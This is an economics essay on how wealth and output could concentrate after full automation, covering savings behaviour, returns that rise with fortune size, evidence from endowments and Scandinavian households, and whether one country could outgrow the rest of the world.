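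Suppose Ada's impatience is 3 percent a year and Ben's is 5 percent. As capital accumulates, the return falls. Once it drops below 5 percent, Ben would rather spend more now than later, but Ada goes on saving until the return reaches 3 percent. The economy then settles at 3 percent, which is just enough for Ada to keep what she has but too low for Ben to keep anything. If Ben has $1 million, a wage of $50,000 and a θ (reluctance to shift spending over time) of 2, his best plan is to spend about $105,000 in the first year and cut that by 1 percent a year. He or his heirs run out of savings after 74 years.

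By then Ben's wealth share is zero, but he still receives $50,000 a year. If Ada's household is one of a hundred with equal wages and owns all the wealth, and a third of income goes to owners, the other ninety-nine households still receive 66 percent of all income.

Wealth can concentrate even when households are equally patient. *Capital Management and Wealth Inequality* (Best and Dogra, 2023) models households that are identical except for their starting wealth. Anyone can earn a higher return by spending time managing their money, but only the rich gain enough to make it worth the time. An extra 5 percentage points is worth $50 million a year on a billion dollars and $500 on $10,000. In the long run, a small minority owns all the capital and manages it full time, while everyone else works for a wage. An equal society could also last in the model, but the arrival of even a few rich households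 would shift it to the unequal outcome. People without capital always have a wage because production in the model requires both capital and labor.

### What full automation removes

Suppose consuming principals make up nine tenths of the population and own half of all wealth, and their share of wealth falls as it would if the wealth of owners who reinvest grew 4 percentage points a year faster than theirs. If a third of income goes to owners and everyone earns the same wage, the group receives 77 percent of income at the start, 64 percent after fifty years and 61 percent after a hundred. Its share can't fall below 60 percent, because its wages alone make up that much of total income. If all income goes to owners, the group's share is 50 percent at the start, 12 percent after fifty years and 2 percent after a hundred, and it keeps falling toward zero.

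The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, worked out how wages could lose their importance without disappearing. In his model, AI can do any job, given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. He separates *bottleneck* work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from *accessory* work, which need not. Energy and logistics are possible examples of the first, and arts and hospitality of the second. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. Output then becomes

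output = A × (computing power + computing power that would replace all the workers)

where A is what a unit of computing power produces. (Accessory work that people still do counts for somewhat less than it would cost to replace.) Capital and labour are now added together, not multiplied, so the return on computing power settles at A and stays there.

A worker's pay settles at the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Restrepo shows that total wages are higher than before AI, because otherwise some workers could leave, set up an economy without AI and earn their old pay. The proof fails if machines use up a finite resource that workers also need, such as land. Even when total wages are higher, they stop growing while output continues to grow, so labour's share of income approaches zero.

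Restrepo's rough figures can be used to estimate how much growth that would take. He puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10^21. At the lower brain figure, eight billion brains equal 80,000 times today's computing power. Labour's share would then be below half after computing power has doubled 17 times and below 1 percent after 23 doublings. At the higher brain figure, getting below 1 percent would take 30 doublings. Nobody knows how much computing it takes to replace a worker, and it could be far less than a brain uses.

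A constant wage protects Ben's share of wealth only if his spending also stays roughly constant. If he lives on $50,000 a year in wages and reinvests the whole return on his fortune, his fortune grows as fast as Ada's. But if he spends half of everything he receives, the wage helps him little. If he starts with $1 million and earns a 30 percent return, his wage is a seventh of his income at first and about 1 percent after eighteen years.

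Labour also allows poor countries to grow faster than rich ones, because they can import equipment that makes their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel cite a 2021 paper by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who point out that this catch-up ends once capital can replace labour. Countries' relative incomes per person would then stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with.

### Inequality that freezes or widens

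Trammell and Patel expect that inequality would be extreme after full automation, even if saving, returns, taxes and luck were equal enough to stop it from rising. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth, and Trammell and Patel estimate that it is well over 0.9 for share ownership. If income came only from assets like shares, its Gini coefficient might settle at around 0.95. The highest income Gini coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

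In the past, accumulating capital lowered returns and raised wages, which corrected some of the inequality it created. Under full automation it would do neither, so if some people persistently saved more or earned higher returns, nothing would stop the wealth gap from widening.

*Uneven Growth* (2022), by Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, connects the two situations. In the simplest version of its model, everyone has the same patience and the same wage, but each owner has a yearly chance p of losing their fortune, perhaps because an heir squanders it. The owner then starts again with only a wage. In an economy of constant size, the growth of the surviving fortunes must replace what the others lose, which gives

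return = ρ + θ × p × (capital's share of income)

where ρ is impatience. With a ρ of 3 percent, a θ of 2 and a p of 4 percent, the return is 5.7 percent if owners receive a third of income, 7 percent if they receive half, and 11 percent as their share approaches the whole. Automation therefore raises returns in this model, because owners must be persuaded to hold more capital.

In the simple model, the richest 1 percent receive 0.01^(1 − capital's share) of all income. This is 5 percent if capital's share is a third, 10 percent if it is half, and 63 percent if it is nine tenths. The 5 percent figure is far below the real American one because the simple model gives everyone the same wage and the same return. Moll and his co-authors found that a fuller version, fitted to American data, could account for part of the observed rise in income and wealth inequality. As capital's share approaches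 100 percent, so does the share of the richest 1 percent, because a family that loses its fortune no longer has a wage to start again with.

### Might capital stop piling up?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may push capital's share of income well above a third. But unless machines can replace people perfectly, he thinks the share can approach 100 percent only if capital keeps accumulating forever. For that to happen, the return on capital must always exceed what savers demand for waiting plus what machines lose in value each year. If the return ever falls below that level, accumulation stops, and workers might still receive 30 or 40 percent of income.

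At an elasticity of 2 in the earlier example, the return starts at 9 percent and falls towards 3 as capital grows. If machines lose 5 percent of their value each year and savers want another 3, accumulation stops early, when the return reaches 8 percent. Albrecht adds that rapid progress raises this required return, because new AI hardware reduces the value of last year's. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 percent of their value a year, compared with the 5 to 10 percent that economists used to assume for capital in general.

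The objection therefore depends on how high the return would be. A return of 9 percent before depreciation could easily fall below what savers demand. Binder's growth rates of 59 percent and more are already net of depreciation, so they far exceed that. If Albrecht is right, the economy would end up close to Becker's result, with the most patient owners holding the capital and everyone else living on a smaller share of income than today.

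### Would people still pay for other people?

In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, argues that wages will remain a substantial part of the economy even if machines can make everything. People value some things, such as a lesson, a haircut, a nurse's attention or a handmade suit, partly because a human provides them. Imas calls the market for such things the relational sector. As automation makes other goods cheap, people have more to spend, and he expects them to spend it increasingly in the relational sector.

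Imas cites a household survey in which the richest fifth of Americans spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth in total, with a much larger ratio for eating out, entertainment and education. He also reports experiments with art prints. A human-made print gained 44 percent in value when people learned it was the only copy, while an AI-generated one gained 21 percent. He also points to Starbucks, which is hiring more baristas after years of cutting staff and automating its stores. Fortune (2026) reported that customers had come to value handwritten notes and ceramic mugs more than efficiency. All this evidence is about how people choose among today's goods, and Imas accepts that labour's overall share may still fall.

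Trammell has shown that a weak taste for human services could be enough. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he considers people whose satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is what machines provide and L is what people provide. Machines can make these people ten times as happy as human services can, but the benefit from each extra unit shrinks quickly. With L fixed at 1, prices that reflect how much people value the last unit of each good give labour 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. The machines' output grows, but its price falls faster.

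Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to approach zero, mainly because people will keep inventing new things for machines to make. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who predicts that people will eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend all their extra money on singers. People still spend almost none of their income on singers, because they now want cars and phones. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink made up over half of American soda sales in 1940 but less than a fifth today, because rivals kept inventing new drinks.

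Joachim Hubmer found that richer American households spend a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods. Labour's share of income still fell in recent decades as the country grew richer, because new technology created more uses for capital.

Human services also take up the customer's time, so someone who prefers a driverless taxi would not take one with a driver even if it were free. Trammell expects the same to happen with much entertainment and care as the automated versions improve. Even if spending on human services stayed high, most of it could go to a few star performers and do little for ordinary workers.

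New inventions could help people who live on wages in another way. A new product is scarce until someone can mass-produce it, so if people always want the newest things, the economy might keep running into new bottlenecks. In a note added in January 2026 to his essay with Patel, Trammell wrote that this might slow or even block the acceleration of growth. He doubted it would do so permanently, and he knew of nobody else who had formally modelled and argued for the possibility.

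### Owners who never have enough

The debate changes if some owners want capital for its own sake. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (June 2026), Patel gave the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who pays for martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta. He could have the company pay him large dividends to spend on human services, but he would rather it built data centres.

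Imas agreed that Patel's argument holds for someone who only wants to accumulate, but he thought this preference was unusual. He said that rich people usually want admiration, and that past industrialists ended up building libraries. He also expected returns to fall as people got enough of what machines make, which would lead the rich to spend more.

Patel doubted that returns could be low during explosive growth. Trammell replied that it depends on how they are measured. If one robot can build a hundred in a year, the return measured in robots is about 10,000 percent. But if robots also become almost a hundred times cheaper relative to ballet tickets, saving for a year barely increases the number of performances an owner can buy. An owner who wants ballet then has little reason to save, unlike one who wants robots, so falling robot prices could widen the gap between them.

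Trammell also thought that people who never have enough already exist. They haven't taken over the economy, he said, because their heirs or foundations spent the money. Longer lives would weaken that check. He added that people might behave this way without loving wealth, because they want lasting political or religious influence or plan to use the money to create as many happy beings as possible. Imas conceded that he had no answer to the possibility that a few such people would be enough.

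Patel raised a further problem for human services. When people buy automated goods, the money leaves the part of the economy where people work for one another, and machines don't spend it on baristas. Suppose that owners who reinvest buy no human services, while everyone else spends a fraction m of their income on them. Everyone else owns a share s of all capital and receives all wages, which make up a share w of total income. Their spending on human services must equal those wages, so

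w = m × [s × (1 − w) + w], which gives w = m × s / [1 − m × (1 − s)]

If m is a quarter, wages are 23 percent of all income when the consuming side owns 90 percent of capital, 14 percent when it owns half, and 3 percent when it owns a tenth. The fall from 23 to 3 percent takes 110 years if the growth gap is 4 points, 29 years if it is 15 points, and about 9 years if it is 50 points. Saving from wages, which these figures ignore, would slow the fall. Human services therefore provide an income floor only while the people who want them still own much of the capital.

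### Who would own the capital?

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, agrees that endless inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises and calls it "basic math". But he thinks the premises are absurd. They assume, among other things, that people will keep owning the capital and understand it well enough to direct it, and that the law will protect property of any size. He asks why a world of superhuman machines would respect ownership rules written for people. If AI systems can own property, he expects them to end up with nearly all of it. If they can't, he thinks it will be hard for them to do business.

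Mowshowitz also cares less about inequality itself. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. He thinks a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort in such a rich economy, as long as somebody could still enforce it. Payments from the tax would replace wage income, but recipients would gain capital only if they saved some of the money.

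Trammell and Patel assume that people own the capital and that AI brings capital-driven growth, so they don't try to settle whether ownership would survive. If it didn't survive, Ben could lose everything at once, however little he spent. If the law let AI systems own capital and one of them reinvested all of its return, Ben would lose ground to it as fast as he does to Ada, and it would have no heirs who might squander its fortune.

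## What if a larger owner grows faster because it is larger?

So far Ada has earned the same return on her first million dollars as on her last, and Ben fell behind her only because he spent. If an owner's return rose with the size of the fortune, Ben would also fall behind because his fortune was smaller. Each dollar he spent would then lower the return on the dollars he kept.

A company that designs a better battery pays for the design once, whether it builds one factory or fifty. If it keeps the design secret, an owner with fifty factories gains fifty times as much from it as an owner with one. This is an example of *internal increasing returns*, where an owner's return rises with its own size. If every company can buy or copy the design, all of them gain, and they gain more in a large economy that produces many designs. This is an example of *shared increasing returns*, where everyone's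 return rises with the size of the whole economy. The two cases affect Ben very differently.

### Growth that becomes infinite on a date

The simplest version of internal increasing returns makes the return proportional to wealth, so an owner with twice as much wealth grows at twice the rate. With W for wealth and k for a constant, wealth then changes each year by

W′ = k × W²

Dividing both sides by W² shows that 1/W falls by the same amount, k, every year. If wealth starts at W0, then 1/W equals 1/W0 − k × t after t years, which gives

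W(t) = W0 / (1 − k × W0 × t)

This is *hyperbolic growth*. Wealth becomes infinite when t equals 1/(k × W0), because the bottom of the fraction is then zero. Since k × W0 is the starting growth rate, an owner who starts at 10 percent a year reaches infinite wealth in ten years. The first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the next one and a quarter. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into ten years.

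Suppose Ada starts with $1 million and Ben with $500,000, and neither spends anything. At first, Ada's wealth grows at 10 percent a year and Ben's at 5 percent.

| Year | Ada's growth rate | Ada's wealth | Ben's wealth | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $1 million | $0.50 million | 33% |
| 5 | 20% | $2 million | $0.67 million | 25% |
| 9 | 100% | $10 million | $0.91 million | 8% |
| 9.9 | 1,000% | $100 million | $0.99 million | 1% |

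Ben loses 8 points of share in the first five years and 24 in the next five. If the gap between the two owners' growth rates had stayed at its initial 5 points, his share would have taken 78 years to fall from 33 to 1 percent. He never becomes poorer, and his money doubles by year ten. In year five, his money is growing faster than ever and he is losing share fairly slowly.

No fortune can be infinite, so the equation must stop applying before the tenth year. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) describes how, in 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of population figures. Their curve reached infinity in November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since halved. Roodman's own curve for world output, which reaches infinity in 2047 (give or take 16 years), has overestimated growth since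 1990. He concludes that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is inherently unstable.

In practice, growth speeds up until it hits a limit, and Ben's final share depends on how high that limit is. Suppose no fortune can grow faster than one doubling a year, roughly Binder's headline estimate for an automated economy. Ada reaches that ceiling after 8.6 years, when Ben owns 11 percent of their combined wealth. Ben reaches it exactly ten years after she does, but by then her fortune has doubled ten more times. From then on both fortunes grow at the same rate, so his stays at about a thousandth of hers. If the ceiling were 30 percent a year, his would end up at a twentieth of hers.

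A small head start does much less damage. If Ben begins with 99 percent of Ada's wealth, he reaches the doubling ceiling about five weeks after her and ends up with 93 percent of what she has. The final gap depends on how long the smaller owner takes to reach the ceiling and how fast the larger one grows in the meantime.

One-off losses, like the one Christiano described, therefore do more damage than they would with a constant return. Suppose Ben and Ada have equal fortunes, and Ben gives away a sixth of his on the first day. With a constant return, he would always have five sixths of Ada's wealth. With internal increasing returns, he reaches the doubling ceiling two years after Ada and ends up with a quarter of her wealth.

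### Adding a habit of spending

Now give Ben and Ada $1 million each and the same starting return of 10 percent. Ada reinvests everything. Ben spends a fraction c of his wealth each year, so his wealth changes by

W′ = k × W² − c × W

The trick with 1/W works here too, and gives

1/W(t) = k/c − (k/c − 1/W0) × e^(c × t)

If Ben spends 4 percent of his wealth a year, his share is 43 percent after five years, 22 percent after nine, and under 4 percent after 9.9 years. With a constant return, if he spent at the same rate, his share would be 41 percent after nine years.

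By year nine, Ben falls behind Ada mostly because his earlier spending left him with a smaller fortune, which earns a lower return. Her fortune earns 100 percent a year and his earns 29 percent. His wealth grows 75 percentage points more slowly than hers, and his spending that year accounts for only 4 of those points.

Wealth takes off only if the term in the formula's brackets is positive, which means k × W0 must be larger than c. An owner whose consumption rate equals the starting return stays the same size forever. One who consumes at a higher rate shrinks, and the decline speeds up because the return shrinks too.

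| Ben's consumption rate | When his own growth becomes infinite | His wealth in year 10, when Ada's does |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Year 11.2 | $8.7 million |
| 4% | Year 12.8 | $3.8 million |
| 8% | Year 20.1 | $1.4 million |
| 10% | Never | $1 million |
| 12% | Never | $0.7 million |

Owners who follow the same payout rule can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose two foundations both pay out 5 percent of their assets a year, and the larger earns 7 percent while the other, half its size, earns 3.5. In the model, the larger foundation's assets would become infinite after about 25 years, and the smaller's would shrink toward zero. If returns did not depend on size, both would grow or shrink at the same rate.

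An owner who spends only a fraction of his income avoids the threshold, because he always saves something. If Ben spends half his income, his growth slows by as much as if he had started with half the wealth, so he takes off in year 20. But by year 9.9 he has only 2 percent of the two owners' combined wealth.

Spending a fixed sum no longer keeps an owner from falling far behind. At a constant return of 10 percent, an owner who started with $1 million and spent $40,000 a year would have 60 percent as much wealth as Ada in the long run. When returns rise with wealth, he has 5 percent as much by year 9.9, although $40,000 is by then less than 1 percent of his fortune.

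### When everyone shares the gains from scale

Suppose instead that Ada and Ben both earn a return that depends on their combined wealth. It still starts at 10 percent and rises without limit, but because it is the same for both, it cancels out of the ratio of their wealth, as before. If Ben starts with half of Ada's wealth and neither spends, he keeps 33 percent of the total however fast they grow.

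If they start equal and Ben spends 4 percent of his wealth a year, his share falls to 45 percent after five years and 41 percent after nine. Growth becomes infinite after about 11 years, slightly later than before because his spending makes total wealth grow more slowly. At that point he still has 39 percent, a loss of 11 percentage points, whereas under internal returns he lost nearly everything by spending at the same rate.

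As long as the total keeps growing, no consumption rate can permanently stop his fortune from growing either. If he spends 12 percent of his wealth a year, his fortune shrinks for a little over three years, until Ada's saving has pushed the common return above 12 percent. After that, his fortune grows.

The proportional rule may exaggerate how much size helps. In a weaker version, the return rises by 19 percent each time wealth doubles, for instance from 10 to 11.9. The next table compares the two versions, with Ben spending 4 percent of his wealth throughout.

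| Whose size raises the return | Effect of a doubling on the return | When growth becomes infinite | Ben's share at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's own | Doubles it | Year 10 | 0% |
| The owner's own | Raises it by 19% | Year 40 | 0% |
| The whole economy's | Doubles it | Year 11 | 39% |
| The whole economy's | Raises it by 19% | Year 43 | 15% |

A weaker internal effect delays Ben's loss but doesn't reduce it. When Ada's growth rate reaches 100 percent a year, he has 22 percent of the total if the effect is strong and less than 1 percent if it is weak, because the weak effect takes 36 years to bring her to that rate and he falls behind the whole time. A stronger *shared* effect helps him because it leaves him fewer years to spend. For a consuming owner, it therefore matters more who captures the gains from scale than how large those gains are.

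Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same hyperbolic equation to countries, and treats trade and copying as the ways one country's gains would spread to the rest.

### Do larger fortunes earn more?

The best-known evidence is Piketty's comparison of the endowments of 850 American universities between 1980 and 2010. In the passage reproduced by Shaplin (2014), the 500 universities with less than $100 million earned an average of 6.2 percent a year after inflation. The 60 with more than $1 billion earned 8.8 percent, and Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned 10.2 percent. If all of them had spent the same fraction of their assets, the size of the small endowments relative to the billion-dollar ones would have halved about every 29 years, and relative to the top three about every 19 years.

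That is a strong effect in ordinary finance but a weak one in the equation. If the typical small fund held $50 million and the typical large one $2.5 billion, each doubling of size would have raised the return by about 6 percent, for example from 7 percent to 7.4 percent. An owner whose return started at 10 percent and rose by the same proportion with each doubling would need more than a century to reach infinite growth.

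Size made much less difference in fiscal 2025, when the median return of endowments with less than $200 million was almost identical to that of endowments with more than $3 billion, according to Cambridge Associates. One year is weak evidence about a thirty-year average, and 2025 may have been unusually good for small funds. Chief Investment Officer's *In ‘Turbulent Year,’ University Endowments Report Average 10.9% Return* credits strong stock markets for the year's results, and small funds depend heavily on ordinary shares. Those with less than $50 million had 44 percent of their money in American shares and only 12 percent in alternatives, a category that includes private equity, according to NACUBO-Commonfund.

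*Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) used tax records to measure the returns of every Norwegian taxpayer from 2004 to 2015. Each krone of net worth earned an average of 3.8 percent a year after inflation. Annual returns were 18 percentage points higher for people at the 90th percentile of net worth than for people at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax.

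An 18-point difference in returns would halve the poorer group's relative wealth every four years, but most of that difference has little to do with investing. The bottom fifth of Norwegians owe more than they own, and interest on the debt makes their returns very negative. For financial assets alone, the difference in returns between the 10th and 90th percentiles was 1.6 points. Above the 80th percentile of net worth, returns rise increasingly steeply, mainly because of shares in private companies.

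*Rich Pickings?* (Bach, Calvet and Sodini, 2020) did something similar for every Swedish household from 2000 to 2007. Seven years of returns are too noisy to show what an asset normally earns, so the paper estimated each household's *expected* return from the kinds of assets it held and those assets' returns over several decades. The table gives these expected returns on net wealth, in percentage points above the Swedish Treasury bill rate. The last column gives the logarithmic average, which is a better guide to a single fortune's long-run growth.

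| Position in the wealth ranking | Ordinary average | Logarithmic average |
|---|---|---|
| 40th to 50th percentile | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 80th to 90th percentile | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 99th to 99.5th percentile | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| Top 0.01 percent | 8.3 | 3.0 |

By the ordinary average, the very richest earn nearly 4 percentage points more than households in the middle. By the logarithmic average they earn slightly less, because 62 percent of their assets are in private companies, often only one or two, and the value of such holdings varies enormously. Returns therefore don't make a typical fortune at the very top grow faster than a middling one. A few of the top fortunes grow explosively while many others shrink, and the winners pull up the group's total. In a VoxEU summary of an earlier version, the three economists calculated that returns alone would increase the top 0.01 percent's share of wealth by 4.5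 percent a year.

### How much of it is size, and how much is risk?

An owner who takes more risk usually earns more on average, and a smaller owner could take the same risk. In *Do The Rich Know Better?*, Tuo Chen, then at Columbia University, tested whether risk explained the higher returns of larger American endowments. His data covered 2000–2013, according to Chief Investment Officer's *The Yale (and Harvard, Stanford, MIT…) Model*. He reproduced Piketty's pattern, with the largest endowment earning 8 percent more than the smallest, all else equal. After he adjusted for how much each fund's return fluctuated, the advantage became negligible or negative. An earlier study, *Do Some University Endowments earn Alpha* (2012), attributed elite universities' success over twenty years mostly to their mix of assets, and found no sign that choosing better managers or timing the market explained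 it.

Bach and colleagues reach the same conclusion for Swedish households. Every wealth group earned close to what a passive investor with the same exposure to shares and property would have earned. They also found that richer American foundations earned more over 28 years, but that their larger exposure to the stock market fully explained the difference.

The Norwegian economists disagree. They find that returns in Norway rise with wealth even after adjusting for how much each person's portfolio fluctuated. This holds even for state-insured deposit accounts, which carry almost no risk, and banks often pay higher interest on larger balances. Some people also earn more than others year after year for reasons that wealth and risk don't explain. An extra year of schooling goes with a return about 0.15 points higher, and a degree in economics or business with another 0.13.

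Bach and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to measurement. The Norwegian study values private companies from their tax records, while the Swedish study uses the stock prices of similar listed companies. Norwegians also hold fewer shares, worth 7.6 percent of national output against 34.3 percent in Sweden, so stock-market risk could explain less of their returns. Fagereng and colleagues tried a valuation closer to the Swedish one and found the same pattern, except that the very richest had lower returns. The Swedish interpretation therefore looks safer for the very richest, who matter most here. The Norwegian evidence is stronger for ordinary savers, whose bank accounts are easy to measure.

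Even if the extra return compensates for risk, size may still cause it. Bach and colleagues compared pairs of Swedish twins, who share much of their upbringing and often their attitudes. The richer twin had a higher expected return, and the link between wealth and return was as strong within pairs as in the whole population. People seem to take more risk once they are richer, so an owner who spends would end up with a more cautious portfolio and fall further behind.

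A principal with a good AI adviser could avoid part of this. The adviser could replace the schooling and financial knowledge that help some Norwegians. It could also tell Ben that Ada's higher return comes from risks he is free to take too, but it could not make him willing to take them. He might even have reason to be more cautious than a small investor today, because after full automation he would have no wage to live on if his investments failed.

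### Why today's advantages would not explode

A larger owner can take more risk, but this cannot produce hyperbolic growth, because the return can rise only as far as what the riskiest assets pay. Large investors' cost advantages cannot produce it either. Trammell and Patel attribute much of the difference between rich and poor investors to fixed costs, such as examining a private company before buying into it, which costs the same for a small stake as for a large one.

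Suppose Ada has $100 million and Ben $50 million, both earn 30 percent, and each must pay $2 million a year for advice and research. This has the same effect on their wealth as consuming $2 million a year. Each needs about $6.7 million to cover the cost forever, and the rest of their wealth grows at 30 percent. Ben's share of their combined wealth falls from 33.3 percent toward 31.7 percent and levels off there. A cost that shrinks relative to the fortune therefore raises the larger owner's share only up to a limit.

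Ben keeps losing ground for as long as he is too small to make the investments open only to large owners. If those investments earn 3 points more a year, his wealth relative to Ada's halves every 23 years. This is similar to the effect of spending 3 percent of his wealth a year, and it adds to the effect of whatever he does spend.

Trammell and Patel think this kind of exclusion could become more common. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today. They attribute the rise to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value, and expect it to continue. In a very unequal economy, firms would also have less reason to sell shares to the public, because ordinary savers would have little money to invest. AI could counter this by making private firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool, but Trammell and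 Patel doubt that the difference in returns would disappear entirely.

Hyperbolic growth would need a return that keeps rising with the owner's size, as it would for a conglomerate that did its own research and kept the results to itself. Studies of university endowments and Scandinavian households can't rule this out, because none included an owner whose machines invented better machines. Such an owner could far outgrow Ben within a decade even if Ben never spent a dollar.

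Pooling would help Ben in either case. If he and a thousand others put their money into one fund, the fund would pay the fixed costs once and qualify for the same investments as Ada. A fund that owned the conglomerate would earn the conglomerate's return. Trammell and Patel suggest letting banks invest savers' deposits more freely, perhaps with stronger deposit insurance, so that small owners could earn what large ones do. Ben would keep his share of the fund, and would lose ground to the other members only if he spent more than they did.

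## Could one country or company outgrow all the others?

A country that kept its inventions to itself might outgrow other countries, just as an owner who did so would outgrow Ben. In an August 2025 post for Forethought, Tom Davidson asked whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone. He called the post speculative and said he held its conclusions lightly.

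He starts from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do people's mental work and, through robots, their physical work. He expects each country's growth to accelerate from then on. If every country follows the hyperbolic equation from the previous section, larger countries always grow faster than smaller ones.

A lead in output can be measured in years. Suppose the leader's output is 50 percent larger than the laggard's. At today's growth of about 3 percent a year, the laggard needs about 14 years to reach the leader's present size. Suppose it stays 14 years behind while growth accelerates. Once output has doubled every two years for 14 years, the leader's output is seven doublings ahead, or 128 times the laggard's.

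### Why the leader needs half the world

The analysis so far assumes that each country grows alone. Davidson argues that if the United States and Britain trade extensively, they grow as one economy, and that the largest trading bloc grows fastest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow without trading, the countries that produce the other three quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it.

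A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, or allies who bring the total past half. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5 percent, so they would lose their majority if Australia left. He thinks a lead in AI could give the United States more than half without allies, much as the Industrial Revolution multiplied Britain's share.

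A bloc that starts with a bare majority of output would not reach 99 percent unless growth became extremely fast. The table converts the leading bloc's starting share into a head start, as in the 14-year example, and shows its final share if growth speeds up until output doubles at a steady pace. The calculation assumes that the two sides neither trade nor copy each other.

| Leading bloc's share at the start | Head start | Final share, doubling every 2 years | Final share, doubling every year | Final share, doubling every month |
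|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.3 years | 61% | 72% | over 99.9% |
| 55% | 6.7 years | 91% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 13.5 years | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Binder makes a similar calculation for military production. If output doubles every year, a side with a two-year head start produces four times as much as the other, or 80 percent of their combined output.

### The price of leaving trade

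No country makes everything it needs. Davidson's example is advanced chips, which depend on steps carried out in many countries. An American chip industry cut off from the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, would have to rediscover what ASML knows.

Davidson replies that a leader could recover from the loss. Suppose a bloc produces 60 percent of world output, and a sudden end to trade cuts everyone's output to a third of its previous level. The bloc still produces 60 percent of the total, and if its output then doubles every year, it regains its old level in 19 months. The leader could also withdraw gradually, so that its output grows more slowly but never falls. Or it could threaten to leave to win a deal that keeps most of the gains from trade and still lets it pull ahead.

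The reply works only if the break hurts both sides about equally. If the others lost nothing and the leader's output fell by two thirds, the leader's share of the total would drop from 60 percent to 33. Losing just one third would bring it level with the others combined. Whether it would lose more than that depends on which side makes the parts that are hardest to replace.

### How much the leader must keep to itself

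Davidson finds one objection fairly convincing, that laggards can copy the leader. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting others' inventions. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Buyers can also take apart a chip or a robot to learn how it works.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that a modest technological lead could become decisive. In his own *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that his "big mistake" was confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

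He compares two projects to identical cars speeding up on a motorway ramp. If each project relies only on its own ideas, the car that entered three seconds earlier stays three seconds ahead, and the distance between them grows. If 90 percent of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, the distance grows only slightly and the lead in seconds shrinks.

A small extension of the hyperbolic model shows how much copying a leader can tolerate. Suppose a fraction f of each side's growth rate depends on its own size, and the remainder comes from techniques that spread to everyone at once. Write R for the leader's output divided by the laggard's. The laggard's growth rate then falls short of the leader's by

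f × (leader's growth rate) × (1 − 1/R)

It follows that R − 1, the leader's proportional advantage, grows by f percent whenever the leader's output grows by 1 percent. By the time the leader has grown by a factor G,

R = 1 + (starting R − 1) × G^f

The next table starts the leader at 60 percent of the total, so R is 1.5, and lets it grow a thousandfold.

| Part of growth that depends on own size (f) | Leader's output as a multiple of the laggard's | Leader's share |
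|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 60% |
| 10% | 2 | 67% |
| 30% | 5 | 83% |
| 50% | 17 | 94% |
| All | 501 | 99.8% |

To pass 99 percent, the leader must prevent about three quarters of what drives its growth from spreading. The table may overstate the leader's advantage, because in it copying lets the laggard grow at most as fast as the leader, whereas Japan and China grew faster than the country they copied.

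Davidson doubts that American companies would voluntarily hold back, because they would be competing to sell AI services and machines abroad. Each sale would make both buyer and seller richer, and the buyer's country would also gain knowledge it had not paid for. To stop this, the US government would have to forbid sales that raise American output. Davidson also points out that most factories and manual workers are outside the United States. American AI systems might direct German workers in German factories to build the first good robots, and those robots would then build more in Germany.

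That would keep output in Germany, but the wealth would belong to whoever owned the factories. Davidson leaves open whether American companies could take most of the profit and gradually buy up the world's physical capital. If they could, and foreign governments didn't tax the profits heavily, American owners might outgrow other owners even though the United States never outgrew other countries.

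He concludes that a country or bloc could outgrow the rest only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop copying. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led alliance that extends today's chip export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also attempt it. He is unsure whether copying would keep such a bloc below 90 percent of world output.

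### Is a six-month lead enough?

Kokotajlo disagreed with him about secrecy. If AI let the leader invent and build at 100 times the normal human pace, engineers elsewhere who took apart an imported machine would still need months to understand it, and by then it would be obsolete. Secrets would also be easier to keep, he argued, because AI systems would do the research and foreign spies would have no human staff to befriend or bribe. He thought even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a big enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

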